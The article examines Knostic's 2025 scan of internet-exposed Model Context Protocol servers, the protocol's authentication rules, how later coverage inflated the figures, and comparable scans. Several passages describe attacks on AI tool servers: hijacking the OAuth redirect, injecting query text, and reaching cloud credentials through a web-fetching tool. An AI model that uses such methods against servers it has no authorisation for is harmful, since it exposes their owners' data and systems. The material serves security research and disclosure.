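# Knostic's 2025 scan of internet-exposed MCP servers

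## MCP servers and why many run without authentication

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A language model on its own only produces text. MCP lets an application built around the model send requests to a separate program, the MCP server, which can read a file, look up a customer record or query a database and return the result. Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer and others on remote machines. In July 2025 the security firm Knostic reported 1,862 MCP servers reachable from the open internet, and all 119 that it checked by hand listed their tools to a caller who had not logged in. Much of the reason is how MCP works and what its rules then required of developers.

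The Model Context Protocol's architecture overview lists three participants. The host is the AI application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The MCP server is the program that supplies outside data and functions. The MCP client is the part of the host that maintains the connection to one server. If Visual Studio Code connects to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and to another server that reads local files, it creates a client for each.

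An MCP server can offer tools (functions it runs on request), resources (data to read) and prompts (reusable templates for instructions to a model). A database server, for example, might offer a tool that runs queries, a resource that describes the database's structure and a prompt containing sample queries. Tools carry most of the risk because they can change or delete things as well as look them up.

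### A weather request, message by message

Clients and servers write their messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, a format for writing requests and replies as structured text. Each request names a method and has an ID, which the reply repeats. Suppose a user asks an AI application about the weather in New York, and the application is connected to a weather server. The June 18, 2025 version of MCP, which was in force that July, prescribed these steps.

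The client opens with a handshake, which Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) page sets out in full. Its "initialize" request contains the protocol version the client supports, a list of the optional features it can handle, and a field called "clientInfo" with a name and version number, such as "ExampleClient" and "1.0.0". The server replies with the same kinds of information about itself, including whether it offers tools. If it does not support the client's version of MCP, it proposes another, and a client that cannot work with that version should disconnect. Otherwise the client sends a short notification that it is ready. (The version of July 28, 2026 has no such handshake, according to Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* page for Ruby developers.)

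The client next sends a "tools/list" request, and the server returns an entry for each tool. In the example on Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) page, the list has one entry, named "get_weather". The entry includes a description of the tool's purpose, which is to get current weather information for a location. It also includes an input schema, which formally defines what the tool accepts, in this case a single piece of text containing a city name or zip code. The host passes this information to the language model, which can then choose the tool.

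In the last step, the client calls the tool by sending a "tools/call" request with the name "get_weather" and the argument "New York". The server runs the function and returns a line of text giving the weather as 72°F and partly cloudy. The host passes the text to the model, which uses it to answer the user.

None of these messages proves who sent them. The caller chooses the name in "clientInfo", so a ten-line script can use the name Claude Desktop. The Model Context Protocol overview gives the field's purpose as debugging and compatibility, and it was never meant as a credential. A server may also issue a session ID during the handshake, which the client must then include in every later request. But the server issues that ID to anyone who completes the handshake, so it shows only that two requests belong to the same session and doesn't identify the client.

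The protocol's main safeguard for tool calls, human approval, does not make up for missing authentication either. The same Model Context Protocol page recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. The host displays those prompts, so a stranger who writes requests by hand, without a host, never sees them.

### Local and remote servers

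Checking a client's identity adds little protection when the server runs on the user's own machine. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) page defines two standard ways of carrying messages. In the first, called stdio (short for standard input and output), the client starts the server as a subprocess, a program controlled by another program. The client writes requests to the server's input and reads replies from its output, without a network connection. Ordinarily, only the program that started the server can send it requests, and that program already runs with the user's permissions.

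The second way is Streamable HTTP, which uses the same protocol as the web. The server runs as an independent process at an address such as "https://example.com/mcp" and can handle many clients at once. Each client message arrives as a new HTTP request. Any machine that can reach the address can send one, and no parent program confirms who sent it. According to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a stdio server stays inside the host's trust boundary, while an HTTP server needs the same authentication and access controls as any other web application.

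The messages are identical over stdio and over a network, so developers can take a server written for one laptop and put it online without redesigning its tools. But a tool written on the assumption that only the laptop's owner will call it will run for anyone once the server is online. For example, a file-reading tool that was harmless under stdio will let strangers read files.

According to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, users at first downloaded MCP servers and ran them on their own machines. But the first version of the protocol included an HTTP transport, so developers could also build remote servers.

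A server can also end up on a network by accident. An HTTP server must choose which of its machine's network addresses to accept connections on. If it binds to 127.0.0.1, an address that always means "this machine", only programs on the same computer can connect. If it binds to 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections through every network interface on the computer. The server works either way, so the developer testing it sees no difference.

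In June 2025, the software security company Backslash Security reported that it had analyzed the code of thousands of publicly available MCP servers intended for local use (Naamnih and Ginzburg, 2025, *Threat Research*). Virtualization Review's *MCP Servers Hit by NeighborJack Vulnerability and More* (2025) puts the number at more than 7,000. The most common weakness, with hundreds of cases, was a server explicitly bound to 0.0.0.0. Backslash named it "NeighborJack" because a person at the next table in a café could connect to a developer's server over the shared Wi-Fi. Dozens of servers had a different flaw that let a caller run arbitrary commands on the machine. Several had both flaws, so anyone on the same network could take over the computer without a password.

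The Backslash study counted published programs with an unsafe setting. It did not scan the internet or measure how many people ran each program or on what networks. A laptop on a home network usually sits behind a router that blocks incoming connections, so only devices on the same network can reach the program. The same program on a rented cloud machine with a public address and no firewall can be reached from anywhere on the internet. Some press coverage also inflated the result. ITPro's *MCP servers used by developers and 'vibe coders' are riddled with vulnerabilities* attributed to Backslash a finding that around half of more than 15,000 servers were dangerously misconfigured or carelessly built. Naamnih and Ginzburg wrote that they had covered about half of the available servers. Even 999 cases of NeighborJack among 7,000 servers would be about one in seven.

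They advised developers to prefer stdio for local tools, and to restrict a server to 127.0.0.1 if it had to use HTTP. By then, the official documentation had a similar warning. The June 2025 Model Context Protocol page on transports recommends that local servers bind only to 127.0.0.1 and that HTTP servers authenticate all connections. Developers who had started earlier may never have seen it. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2024), the page for the first version, now also includes the warning, but an early copy on the specification site has none, so the maintainers evidently added it later.

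### Authentication, authorization and OAuth

Authentication establishes who a caller is, and authorization determines what that caller may do. For example, a company's sales database might authenticate an employee by password, then authorize her to read customer records but not delete them. A server without authentication can still limit what its tools do, but it must apply the same limits to everyone.

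MCP's rules on authentication build on OAuth, a widely used standard for granting a program limited access to an account or service. For example, OAuth lets a calendar app read someone's email account without receiving the password. The app instead holds an access token, a string of characters that represents a specific permission and usually expires.

Under the March 2025 authorization rules of Model Context Protocol (2025), an MCP server rejects a client's request that has no token with the HTTP status code 401, "Unauthorized". The client then opens a browser window, where the user logs in and grants access. The client receives a temporary code, exchanges it for an access token, and includes the token in every later HTTP request. The server checks the token each time and returns another 401 if it is invalid or expired.

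The client sends the token in a header of the HTTP request, outside the JSON-RPC message, so the handshake, tool listing and tool call in the weather example would read the same with or without a login. An unauthenticated server answers anyone, but a protected server can refuse the first request from a client without a valid token, before that client sees the list of tools.

### What the specification required

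The first version of MCP, dated November 5, 2024, had no rules for authentication or authorization. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) states that they "are not currently part of the core MCP specification," but that clients and servers may negotiate their own arrangements. For MCP's first four months, a developer who wanted to protect a remote server had to invent a method and hope that clients would support it.

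Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) page says the March 26, 2025 version added a comprehensive authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, the draft successor to the OAuth 2.0 standard. The framework covers how a client finds the login page, how it registers with a server it has not used before, and how both sides must handle tokens.

Accounts differ on whether OAuth 2.1 was compulsory. Zhou and colleagues write that the March revision made it "the mandatory framework for HTTP-based authentication flows". The Model Context Protocol text begins with "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations", but a few lines later it states that "MCP auth implementations MUST implement OAuth 2.1".

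These statements are compatible when read carefully. The Model Context Protocol specification uses its capitalized words as defined in RFC 2119, an internet standards document. "MUST" marks an absolute requirement, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, and "OPTIONAL" leaves the choice to the developer. The "MUST" in the March rules applies to "MCP auth implementations", meaning software whose developer has already decided to include authorization. If a server has authorization, that authorization must follow OAuth 2.1, but a server without any does not violate this rule.

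Even for developers who support authorization over HTTP, conforming to the framework is only a recommendation ("SHOULD") in the opening paragraph. Servers that use stdio should not follow the framework and should instead take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings that the user's own system passes to the program. It is therefore fair to call OAuth "mandatory" within the framework, but misleading to imply that every remote server had to check its callers.

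The version of June 18, 2025 tightened the framework and kept the opening sentence. The main change was to separate running the tools from issuing the tokens. In the March rules' worked example, one program did both, so in practice the developer of a weather tool also had to build a login system. Under the new rules, a separate authorization server handles logins and issues tokens, and the MCP server only has to check them (Parecki, 2025). Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) page classed MCP servers as "resource servers", an OAuth term. Each protected server also had to publish a document giving the location of its authorization server.

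The June rules also dealt with stolen and misdirected tokens. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) authorization text, a client requesting a token must name the MCP server it intends to use the token with, and that server must reject any token issued for a different one. Without this check, someone who obtained a user's token for one service could use it to get into another. Servers also must not pass a client's token to other services, which might wrongly treat it as already checked. These rules protect users of servers that have authorization, but the June version changed nothing for servers without it.

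Other parts of the June version of the Model Context Protocol specification are stricter. Its page on transports recommends authentication for all HTTP connections, with a "SHOULD", and its page on tools requires, with a "MUST", that servers "implement proper access controls", but doesn't define "proper". The rules in force in July 2025 therefore allowed a remote server to run without a login, against the maintainers' recommendation, if open access could count as proper for the tools it offered. Authorization remains optional in the 2026 draft.

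Not every MCP server needs a login. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) describes a remote server that gives read-only access to public documentation and does not need to identify its users. OpenAI's *Authentication* page for developers says many servers can work in a read-only, anonymous mode, but recommends authentication for anything that exposes customer-specific data or lets a caller make changes. Under that guidance, the weather server can stay open, but the sales database should require authentication. In July 2025, developers had to make this decision themselves, and those who never considered it ended up with open servers.

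## The Knostic scan: method, findings and limits

Knostic sells software that limits what AI assistants reveal to each employee of a company, which it calls "need-to-know" access control. For example, an assistant that can search all of a company's documents should still keep the payroll file from people with no right to see it. Gadi Evron, a serial entrepreneur, and Sounil Yu, a former chief security scientist at Bank of America, founded the firm in 2023. It had about 30 employees in June 2025, according to Virginia Business' *Knostic raises $16m to secure generative AI data* (2025), which quoted Yu's pitch that AI systems "can't keep a secret." Knostic therefore stands to gain from worry about exposed AI systems. This is a good reason to separate what the team observed from what it concluded, though it does not make the scan wrong.

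Knostic described the work in three blog posts: a main report, a walkthrough of the search and an account of how the team wrote its software. The main report was online by July 18, 2025, the date of an archived copy linked in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage mirrors.

### How the team found the servers

The team began with Shodan, a search engine for devices and services reachable on the internet. Shodan connects to internet addresses and stores the responses, such as a web page or the technical headers sent with it. Researchers can then search those records without contacting every address themselves. Choosing the search terms is difficult. Knostic explains in the walkthrough that a search for "http" returns billions of results, while a search for one obscure server version may return none.

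The team used more than 100 Shodan filters, which Goldberg sorts into four kinds in the main report, *Exposing the Unseen*. Some matched the language of the protocol, such as the phrase "Model Context Protocol" or the label "jsonrpc": "2.0" that every MCP message has. Others matched signs of Server-Sent Events, which MCP servers often use to stream messages over a web connection. A third group matched common addresses such as "/mcp" and "/api/mcp", which often appear as links on a server's home page. The rest matched traces of the software that developers use to build MCP servers, such as a header naming uvicorn, a program that runs Python web applications.

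Few of these traits can identify an MCP server on their own, because many unrelated services use JSON-RPC and many kinds of websites run on uvicorn. The team therefore combined filters, for instance by searching for pages that both mentioned "mcp" and used Server-Sent Events. It began with broad searches, looked for new patterns in the results and refined the list over several rounds. Knostic still describes the output as a "massive, noisy list of potential targets".

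A second program then contacted each candidate and attempted the MCP handshake. It sent an "initialize" request to the server's root address, giving its own name as "mcp-scanner". An ordinary web server may return a success code to almost any request, so the program also checked the content of the reply. The reply had to use JSON-RPC 2.0, repeat the request's ID, and contain a result rather than an error, with the fields that MCP prescribes, such as the server's name and version. If the root address failed, the program repeated the procedure at other common addresses, including "/mcp", "/sse" and "/v1/messages".

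The program sent no password or token, so Goldberg describes the servers on the map as those that "responded to unauthenticated, protocol-compliant handshake requests".

In the final step, the team checked 119 of the servers by hand, sending each a "tools/list" request. It counted a server as active, fully configured and able to accept commands if the server returned a list. Screenshots in the posts show the official MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, connected to an exposed server.

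### Software written with Claude

Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the scanner's code. Goldberg explains in *Automating the MCP Servers Discovery with Claude Sonnet 4* that the team wanted to see how attackers with little programming skill might approach the task. The team first gave the model a long description of a scanner that would run many Shodan searches at once, handle errors and rate limits, and merge the results into a single list without duplicates. Further requests added a spreadsheet of results and a log of how many hits each filter produced.

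Goldberg compares this with "vibe coding", in which a person accepts a model's code without reading it closely, but adds that Knostic's staff reviewed every line for logic errors and security holes. Goldberg estimates that the work would otherwise have taken several months. Goldberg gives few measurements, and none of how long the work actually took, but the method is simple enough that the main point is believable. Anyone with a Shodan account and a capable model, including people with malicious intent, could have assembled much the same list in July 2025.

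### What Knostic observed, and what it feared

Besides the 1,862 exposed servers and the 119 open tool lists, Knostic reported that many servers had various bugs and were unstable when the team connected to them, but Goldberg does not say how many.

Goldberg considered the total low. Other servers might be running on private networks, which the scan could not reach, but Goldberg still took the number as a sign that MCP adoption had "a long way to go". The instability also suggested an immature technology that people were still trying out. That was a reasonable guess eight months after the protocol's release, but the count of 1,862 is weak evidence for it, because it depends on what the filters could recognize and leaves out any server that required a login at first contact. Well-run companies were presumably the most likely to operate such servers.

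The walkthrough goes on to describe what an attacker might do with an open server:

- steal data, for example by using a careless file-reading tool to open the system's list of user accounts, or in the worst case run commands and take over the machine;
- run up bills, for example by using a tool connected to a company's Amazon cloud account to start the most expensive machines a thousand times over;
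- collect passwords, access tokens and keys stored on the server, and use them to enter other services.

Knostic presents all of these harms as possibilities and reports no case of any of them. It also does not report that any of the 119 servers offered a file-reading tool or a connection to a cloud account. The harms are realistic for a server that has such a tool and runs it for strangers, but the scan did not establish how many servers, if any, did both.

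Knostic's team never sent a "tools/call" request, because doing so could have cost the servers' owners money or changed their data. Knostic treated this as an ethical limit, which was the right decision for researchers who had no permission from the owners. As a result, the scan left open the most important question, which is whether the servers would run their tools without credentials. A server can show its tools to everyone and still require credentials before it runs one.

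Several readers on Hacker News made this objection within days. One wrote that anyone could read the tool list on their company's public MCP server, but that using the tools required a login. Another argued that an MCP server is supposed to show its tool list. Later research by Wiz supports the distinction. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that about 70% of exposed servers gave an anonymous caller their full list of tools, but only about 42% returned real data. Knostic therefore went beyond what it had tested when it concluded that a server with a readable list was "capable of receiving commands".

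A tool list can be sensitive even if the tools are locked. Its names and descriptions may reveal which internal systems a company has connected and what inputs they accept, which would help an attacker. A public weather service's tool list, however, is just documentation. Knostic did not publish the contents of the 119 lists, so it is unclear which kind it mostly found.

Other readers complained about this gap. One asked what people were exposing, what share of the tools could change data rather than only read it, and how many servers looked alike, which would suggest copies of the same tutorial. The team had the data to answer these questions at least for the 119. Its posts give no breakdown by tool, owner, industry or country, and do not mention whether Knostic warned any of the owners.

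The missing breakdown also weakens Knostic's repeated description of the servers it mapped as "production" systems, which is best treated as a label rather than a finding. In software, a production system is one in real use, as opposed to a test or a demonstration. Knostic does not explain how it told them apart, and its published method could not do so, because a student's forgotten experiment on a rented machine would pass the handshake and list its tools just as a bank's live system would. The bugs and instability fit an experiment at least as well as a live system.

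### What 119 out of 119 can prove

A perfect score in a sample sounds conclusive, and under one condition it nearly would be. Suppose that some share *p* of the 1,862 servers would have refused to list their tools. If the team picked its 119 at random, the chance of drawing none of those servers is about (1 − *p*)^119. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/119) ≈ 0.025.

If more than about 2.5% of the 1,862 servers had refused to reveal their tools, a random sample of 119 would have missed all of them less than one time in twenty. So, with 95% confidence, at most about 46 servers would have refused. (An exact calculation, which accounts for no server being drawn twice, lowers this to 44.) If the sample was random, 119 servers are enough to describe the whole list.

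The formula requires a random sample, and Knostic does not say how it chose the 119 servers. If the team took the first servers on the list, or the ones that responded most reliably, the formula does not apply. In particular, the team may have left out unstable servers, since anyone checking by hand would be tempted to skip a server that kept crashing. Unless the sample was random, the result covers only those 119 servers, about 6% of the total, and can't be extended to the 1,743 that Knostic did not check by hand.

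Knostic's program listed only servers that returned a valid handshake reply, so it excluded any protected server that answered the first request with a 401 error. Sampling the list at random would not have corrected this.

Knostic's scan could not detect protected MCP servers that turned away its first request, so its finding that 100% of sampled servers were open is not an estimate of the share of all MCP servers that lacked authentication. If the internet had 1,862 open servers in July 2025, the scan would have found those 1,862 and reported that every server in its sample was open, whether there were 100 such protected servers or 100,000.

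The manual check was only partly circular, because a server may complete the handshake with anyone and ask for credentials only when the caller requests the tool list. Knostic found no servers of this kind in its sample. This suggests that developers who left the handshake open rarely protected the tool list, at least among the servers that Knostic checked. The result also proves that open servers existed and that outsiders could find them easily, which was worth reporting at a time when the specification let developers leave out authorization altogether.

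Knostic could have estimated the larger share by counting the candidates that returned a 401. Any protected website may return a 401, so the count would have given only a rough idea of how many servers the method excluded. Knostic's posts do not give that count or the total number of candidates that Shodan produced.

### How the figure grew in the retelling

The most common distortion, which applies a finding from 119 tested servers to all 1,862, began with Knostic. Goldberg's report opens by describing all the servers as insecure and open to "anyone asking", but later describes "many" of them as lacking authentication. The stronger wording is partly defensible, because a server that completes the handshake reveals some of its features, and by Knostic's account all 1,862 did that. But the firm's announcement, as republished in CIO Influence's *Knostic’s AI Security Research Unveiled*, begins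 by stating that all 1,862 allowed unauthenticated access to their tool listings, which the team had confirmed for only 119.

Others soon shortened the claim further. The software company Pomerium included the scan in its round-up for July 2025. NHI Mgmt Group's *MCP security gaps* summarizes Pomerium's version as 1,862 servers "without authentication or access controls", although no one had tested access controls on the tools themselves.

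Later coverage also left the scan's date unclear. In January 2026 a personal AI assistant called Clawdbot, since renamed, became very popular, and many people installed it on rented servers without securing it. VentureBeat quoted a security entrepreneur's warning that thousands of Clawdbots were live with no authentication, then cited Knostic's 1,862 servers in support without saying when the scan took place. An article excerpted in Briefly's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* called it "a recent scan" that showed how big the problem had become, though the scan was six months old by then. VentureBeat itself dates the surge in Clawdbot's use to the last quarter of 2025, so the July figure is not evidence about Clawdbot.

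The most serious addition to Knostic's findings comes from Gentyala (2026), a security consultant at the IT company HCLTech. *The Agentic Trust Deficit*, published in March 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, states that Knostic's "forensic analysis" had revealed production systems with write access to financial databases, social media accounts and customer records. None of Knostic's three posts contains this claim or describes any forensic analysis. The team read tool lists but did not call any tools, so it could at most have seen a tool described as having such access.

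Gentyala gives no source, and the claim does not seem to have appeared in this form before. The nearest precedent is a threat bulletin from Anvilogic, *No Auth, No Control* (August 31, 2025), which attributes to one of the researchers the observation that many servers revealed connectors to legal databases, internal dashboards and cloud management systems. The three posts don't include that observation either. A member of the team may have shared it with a journalist, and a tool list could reveal such connectors. But a visible connector to a legal database is a much weaker finding than permission to alter a financial database.

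In the same article, Gentyala also treats 119 out of 119 as a baseline, writing that the percentage of unauthenticated servers had "declined to 41 percent" by February 2026. The article's only earlier percentage is Knostic's 100%, which came from a list that already excluded protected servers. Comparing the two would show a steep fall even if no developer had changed anything.

Gentyala (2026) later repeated the write-access claim in a May 11 article about the 1,862 servers in CSO Online, a magazine for security managers, according to the summary in Vocolife's *1,800+ MCP Servers Exposed*. Rankiteo published a record that misreported the scan as a data breach detected in June 2024, with financial databases and social media accounts among the "data compromised". Rankiteo also claimed that attackers removed data through EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Gentyala's March article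 discusses separately.

Aviatrix, a cloud security company, dates the discovery to early 2024, months before the protocol's release, and says MCP stands for "Management Control Plane". Its account includes an estimated three days of downtime and a loss of $500,000.

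## What other scans and tests found on exposed servers

Other researchers began counting MCP servers on the open internet at about the same time as Knostic. The security company Trend Micro, whose research now carries the name TrendAI, published counts in *MCP Security* in July 2025 and in *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* a few months later. *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?*, by Cruz at the cyber-risk company Bitsight, describes another count, which SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) dates to December 11, 2025.

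Four more studies followed in 2026. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* uses the company's own scans of the public internet. GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* reports work that an incident-response team did in under a day. The other two are research papers, one by Zhou and colleagues and the other, *Exposed by Design*, by the independent researcher Padilla (2026).

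| Scan | Date | How the team found candidates | Servers confirmed | Share without authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendAI | July 2025 | Not stated | 492 | Not measured |
| TrendAI, update | A few months later | Not stated | 1,467 | Not measured |
| Cruz (Bitsight) | December 2025 | Hostnames containing "mcp", telltale HTTP headers | About 1,000 | Not measured |
| Censys | April 28, 2026 | Its own internet scans | 12,520 services (over 21,000 by May 6) | Not measured |
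| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | Two search engines, Shodan and FOFA | 7,973 | 40.55% (OAuth 30.45%, fixed tokens or keys 29%) |
| GuidePoint Security | June 2026 | A search for one family of server software | 2,045 | Not measured |
| Padilla | July 2026 | Eleven sources, including software registries | 640 | 23% of the 464 found in one run |

"Not measured" means that the team counted only servers that answered without credentials, so it had no total to compare them with.

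### Why the counts do not form a trend

From April to July 2026, the totals fall from 12,520 to 7,973, 2,045 and 640 because each team was counting something different. The number of MCP servers almost certainly did not collapse that summer.

In July 2025, TrendAI reported 492 servers and Knostic 1,862, almost four times as many, but they used different criteria. Knostic counted any server that completed a handshake, while TrendAI counted servers with neither client authentication nor encryption and does not explain how it found them. TrendAI's later total was nearly three times its first. These two totals are the most comparable counts here, although the update does not describe its method either.

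Censys recorded an even faster rise, from 12,520 services to more than 21,000 in eight days. It had started scanning for MCP only on April 24, so most of the increase probably came from finding servers that were already online. Censys also counts services rather than machines. The 12,520 services shared 8,758 IP addresses, with 177 at a single address. More than a third of the services responded only to requests that used the right hostname, so a scan using only IP addresses would have missed them.

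GuidePoint looked only for servers running uvicorn, one of the traits in Knostic's filters. It found 2,305 open servers, then cut the number to 2,045 because one block of addresses had returned more than 250 identical entries. A single news-gathering server appeared 260 times in GuidePoint's results, 258 of them on one company's network, so one operator can add a tenth to a smaller scan's total. Censys found 262 servers with the same name.

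### How many servers lack authentication

Zhou and colleagues included protected servers. They sent a handshake request to each of 28,715 candidates, and 7,973 answered as MCP servers. Of those, 3,233 exposed their tools without authentication. Two researchers checked a random 100 of the 7,973 by hand and found one false positive.

This is the best available estimate, but it is probably somewhat high. Like Knostic's scan, it missed protected servers that answer a handshake with only a 401 error. The search engines can also miss servers behind content delivery networks, which relay a site's traffic and hide its address. Large companies often use these networks. A smaller error lowers the estimate. The team examined 1,118 of the servers it had classed as using OAuth and found that 32 required no authentication.

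Padilla reports a lower figure from one July run, in which 106 of 464 servers accepted tool calls without any credential. All 464 had completed a handshake with an anonymous caller, so many servers that accept anonymous connections may still require credentials for tool calls, as Knostic's critics on Hacker News had argued. *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives the newest figure, which is higher. It reports on December 2 that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication, based on data from a service called AllMCPs.

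Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the source code of 14,353 servers in the public MCP registry for signs of risky settings, without contacting any of the servers. The search flagged 9.57% for unauthenticated exposure to a network. In a sample checked by hand, 30 of 42 such flags were correct, which lowers the estimate to about 7%. This share is much smaller than Zhou's 40.55%, but both can be right because the 14,353 servers include programs that people run only on their own computers.

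Percentages of "risky" servers need even more caution. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a July study in which existing security scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers risky. The study's researchers judged those ratings unreliable. Schipper's own scanner put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, examined configuration data from inside hundreds of thousands of cloud environments in 2025. Its *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026), published in April 2026, found MCP servers in at least 80% of environments, "with 5% Internet-facing." It is unclear what the 5% is a share of. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026) reports this as 5% of all environments, while the news site Techzine reports it as 5% of those with MCP servers, which would be about 4% of the total.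 Later Wiz research found internet-facing servers in about one in six environments with MCP. The increase may reflect growth, a broader definition of exposure, or both. All these figures cover servers that outsiders can reach, including those that require credentials.

### What the open servers offered

Censys sorted its 12,520 services by matching their tool names against a set of patterns. It found that 1,056 (8.4%) offered database access. Many of these advertised a tool that would run any query a caller sent, which could include commands to change or delete data. Another 687 (5.5%) offered control of the system itself, such as running commands or managing processes.

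In the "system control" group, only about 90 servers had a tool called "run_command", "shell_exec" or something similar. Others offered screenshots and control of the mouse and keyboard. One server, apparently on someone's personal laptop, listed tools for running commands and reading the clipboard. Among the smaller groups, Censys counted 145 services for email and other notifications and nine that appeared to process payments. Most of the 411 services for financial trading only supplied data such as stock prices.

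Some of the roughly 1,000 servers in Bitsight's scan had equally powerful tools. Cruz found one server that could delete programs running on a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that share a company's workload) or execute commands inside those programs. Another listed the accounts and users in a customer-management system. A third could send WhatsApp messages in bulk, which a spammer could exploit, and a fourth ran shell commands.

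In its second scan, TrendAI found 70 hosts with a tool for running database queries and at least three servers with tools for reading patients' medical notes. At least eight of the 492 servers in its first scan could manage a company's cloud resources.

GuidePoint Security's results include 28 healthcare servers, a server with tools for placing live stock orders, and three home-automation systems on residential connections, with tools that could control locks and thermostats. Claude sorted these servers into categories, and GuidePoint checked only some of the categorizations. One tool description revealed the machine's name, operating system and user account.

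### Public services, demonstrations and decoys

Some of these servers are open on purpose. Cruz found several that simply let AI applications read the public documentation for a product or service.

Others are probably experiments. Censys found that 5,336 services (42.6%) had exactly the same tools as at least one other, which partly answers a Hacker News reader who had asked how many of Knostic's servers looked alike. The figure does not measure how many people had copied a tutorial, because companies running the same commercial product would also match. But 69 services were named just "weather", like the example in MCP's documentation.

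A third group is honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do. Cruz found more than 1,100 cases where a request to "/sse", a common address for MCP servers that use an older transport, returned the same reply and session ID. In the samples Cruz checked, the machines had hundreds of open ports and never returned valid MCP data. Bitsight did not count them, but accepting any plausible reply at that address would have more than doubled its total. TrendAI does not say whether it screened for decoys, and 1,227 of the 1,467 servers in its update used the older transport.

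Censys found a server across 18 hosts that had "prod" and "corp" in its name and offered production settings and what looked like API keys. None of the data appeared real, and Censys concluded that the server was most likely a honeypot or a test. Censys also acknowledges that even a genuine server may list tools that do not work or that need a personal token.

These explanations account for an unknown share of the open servers. A test server that runs shell commands for anyone is still dangerous, even if it holds no valuable data, because a stranger can take over the machine and use it to attack others.

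### Tests that used the tools

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the servers without authentication to find out which held real data. Most were test or demonstration deployments with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer-management system, meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The team reported the exposure to the affected party. The paper does not say how many servers the team examined, so this case cannot be used to estimate how many others hold such data.

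Wiz found more serious cases, including unauthenticated servers run by Fortune 500 companies. Across the servers it investigated, it found employees' personal data, business records and tools that could write to or delete from production systems. Some servers let outsiders run code or reach cloud credentials. Not all of the open servers, therefore, are experiments or decoys.

A server with a badly built login can still be vulnerable. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, coincidentally the same number Knostic checked by hand. They found 325 flaws in total, with at least one in every server.

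The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, was that an unknown client could register any address to receive the temporary code issued after a user logs in. An attacker could register their own address, send a victim a link to the real login page, receive the code once the victim had logged in, and exchange it for an access token. This is harder than calling an open server, because the victim must follow the link and approve the request.

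The 119 servers were not typical of those with OAuth. The team chose from servers that let clients register themselves, where this flaw occurs, and had to leave out 316 whose owners restricted access more tightly.

Padilla tested the servers' tools more aggressively, using a purpose-built program, Corvus. Of the 640 servers found in July 2026, 414 went through the full set of tests, and Padilla confirmed 68 vulnerabilities by hand. By the time of the paper, 19 of the vulnerabilities were public and 49 were under a 90-day embargo to give developers time to fix them.

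In one case, Corvus sent a document-search tool a piece of text that the database would interpret as part of a command. The tool returned far more data than usual, which indicated that an outsider could alter the query. In another, Corvus directed a web-fetching tool to an internal address where Amazon's cloud keeps temporary credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3, and Padilla concluded that the credentials could be reached. The delay is weaker evidence than the extra data, because a blocked connection can also be slow to fail.

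Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers (380 of 414) lacked OAuth. Some of these may still have required authentication, since a server can use an API key or a fixed token instead. Padilla draws this distinction in the results but later refers to "the 91.8% rate of unauthenticated servers." The separate count of 106 among 464 is the better guide to how many servers required no authentication. However, that count is hard to reconcile with Padilla's statement in the ethics section that all testing was on servers with no authentication requirement.

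Padilla's count of shell tools also needs checking. The paper reports 687 tools for running shell commands across the 640 servers, none requiring a login. Three months earlier, Censys had reported 687 system-control services in a far larger set. The match may be a coincidence. But Padilla never rated more than 41 servers "critical" in a single run, a label the paper equates with unauthenticated shell access, so those servers would each need many such tools to reach 687.

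The paper also reports that 193 of 464 servers (41.6%) disappeared between July 21 and July 24. Padilla attributes this to short-lived deployments, such as previews and test runs. That fits the signs of experimentation in other scans, but rapid turnover should also bring new servers, and the second run found only 25 despite starting with a longer list of candidates. Some of the missing servers may have been temporarily offline or blocking the scanner. Servers rated critical were less likely to disappear, with 9 of 41 (22%) missing from the second run.

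### The ethics of testing other people's servers

GuidePoint Security listed the servers' tools but did not use them, because doing so "would mean accessing data we are not authorized to see." Censys and Knostic set themselves the same limit. A scan that only lists tools cannot distinguish a real customer database from a demonstration, so the researchers may not know which owners most urgently need a warning.

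Zhou and colleagues presumably had to query the customer-management system to learn that its records were real. Doing so intruded on the company's data but let them report a serious leak. In their OAuth tests, they used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's.

Padilla accepted more risk by using Corvus to send attack inputs to the tools of live servers. One of its checks could call an arbitrary tool to see whether the server's tool list changed afterward. Padilla kept no data, limited the number of connections and left out tests designed to overload a server. The paper justifies the work on the grounds that the servers were publicly reachable, each probe was small and disclosure followed. It does not rely on the owners' consent.

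Those precautions cannot make an unknown tool safe to call. On a server like the Kubernetes one that Cruz found, calling an arbitrary tool might shut down a running program. The text that made the document-search tool return extra data is harmless in a search, but it could cause a badly written deletion tool to delete every record.

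## Attacks on exposed servers and the industry's response

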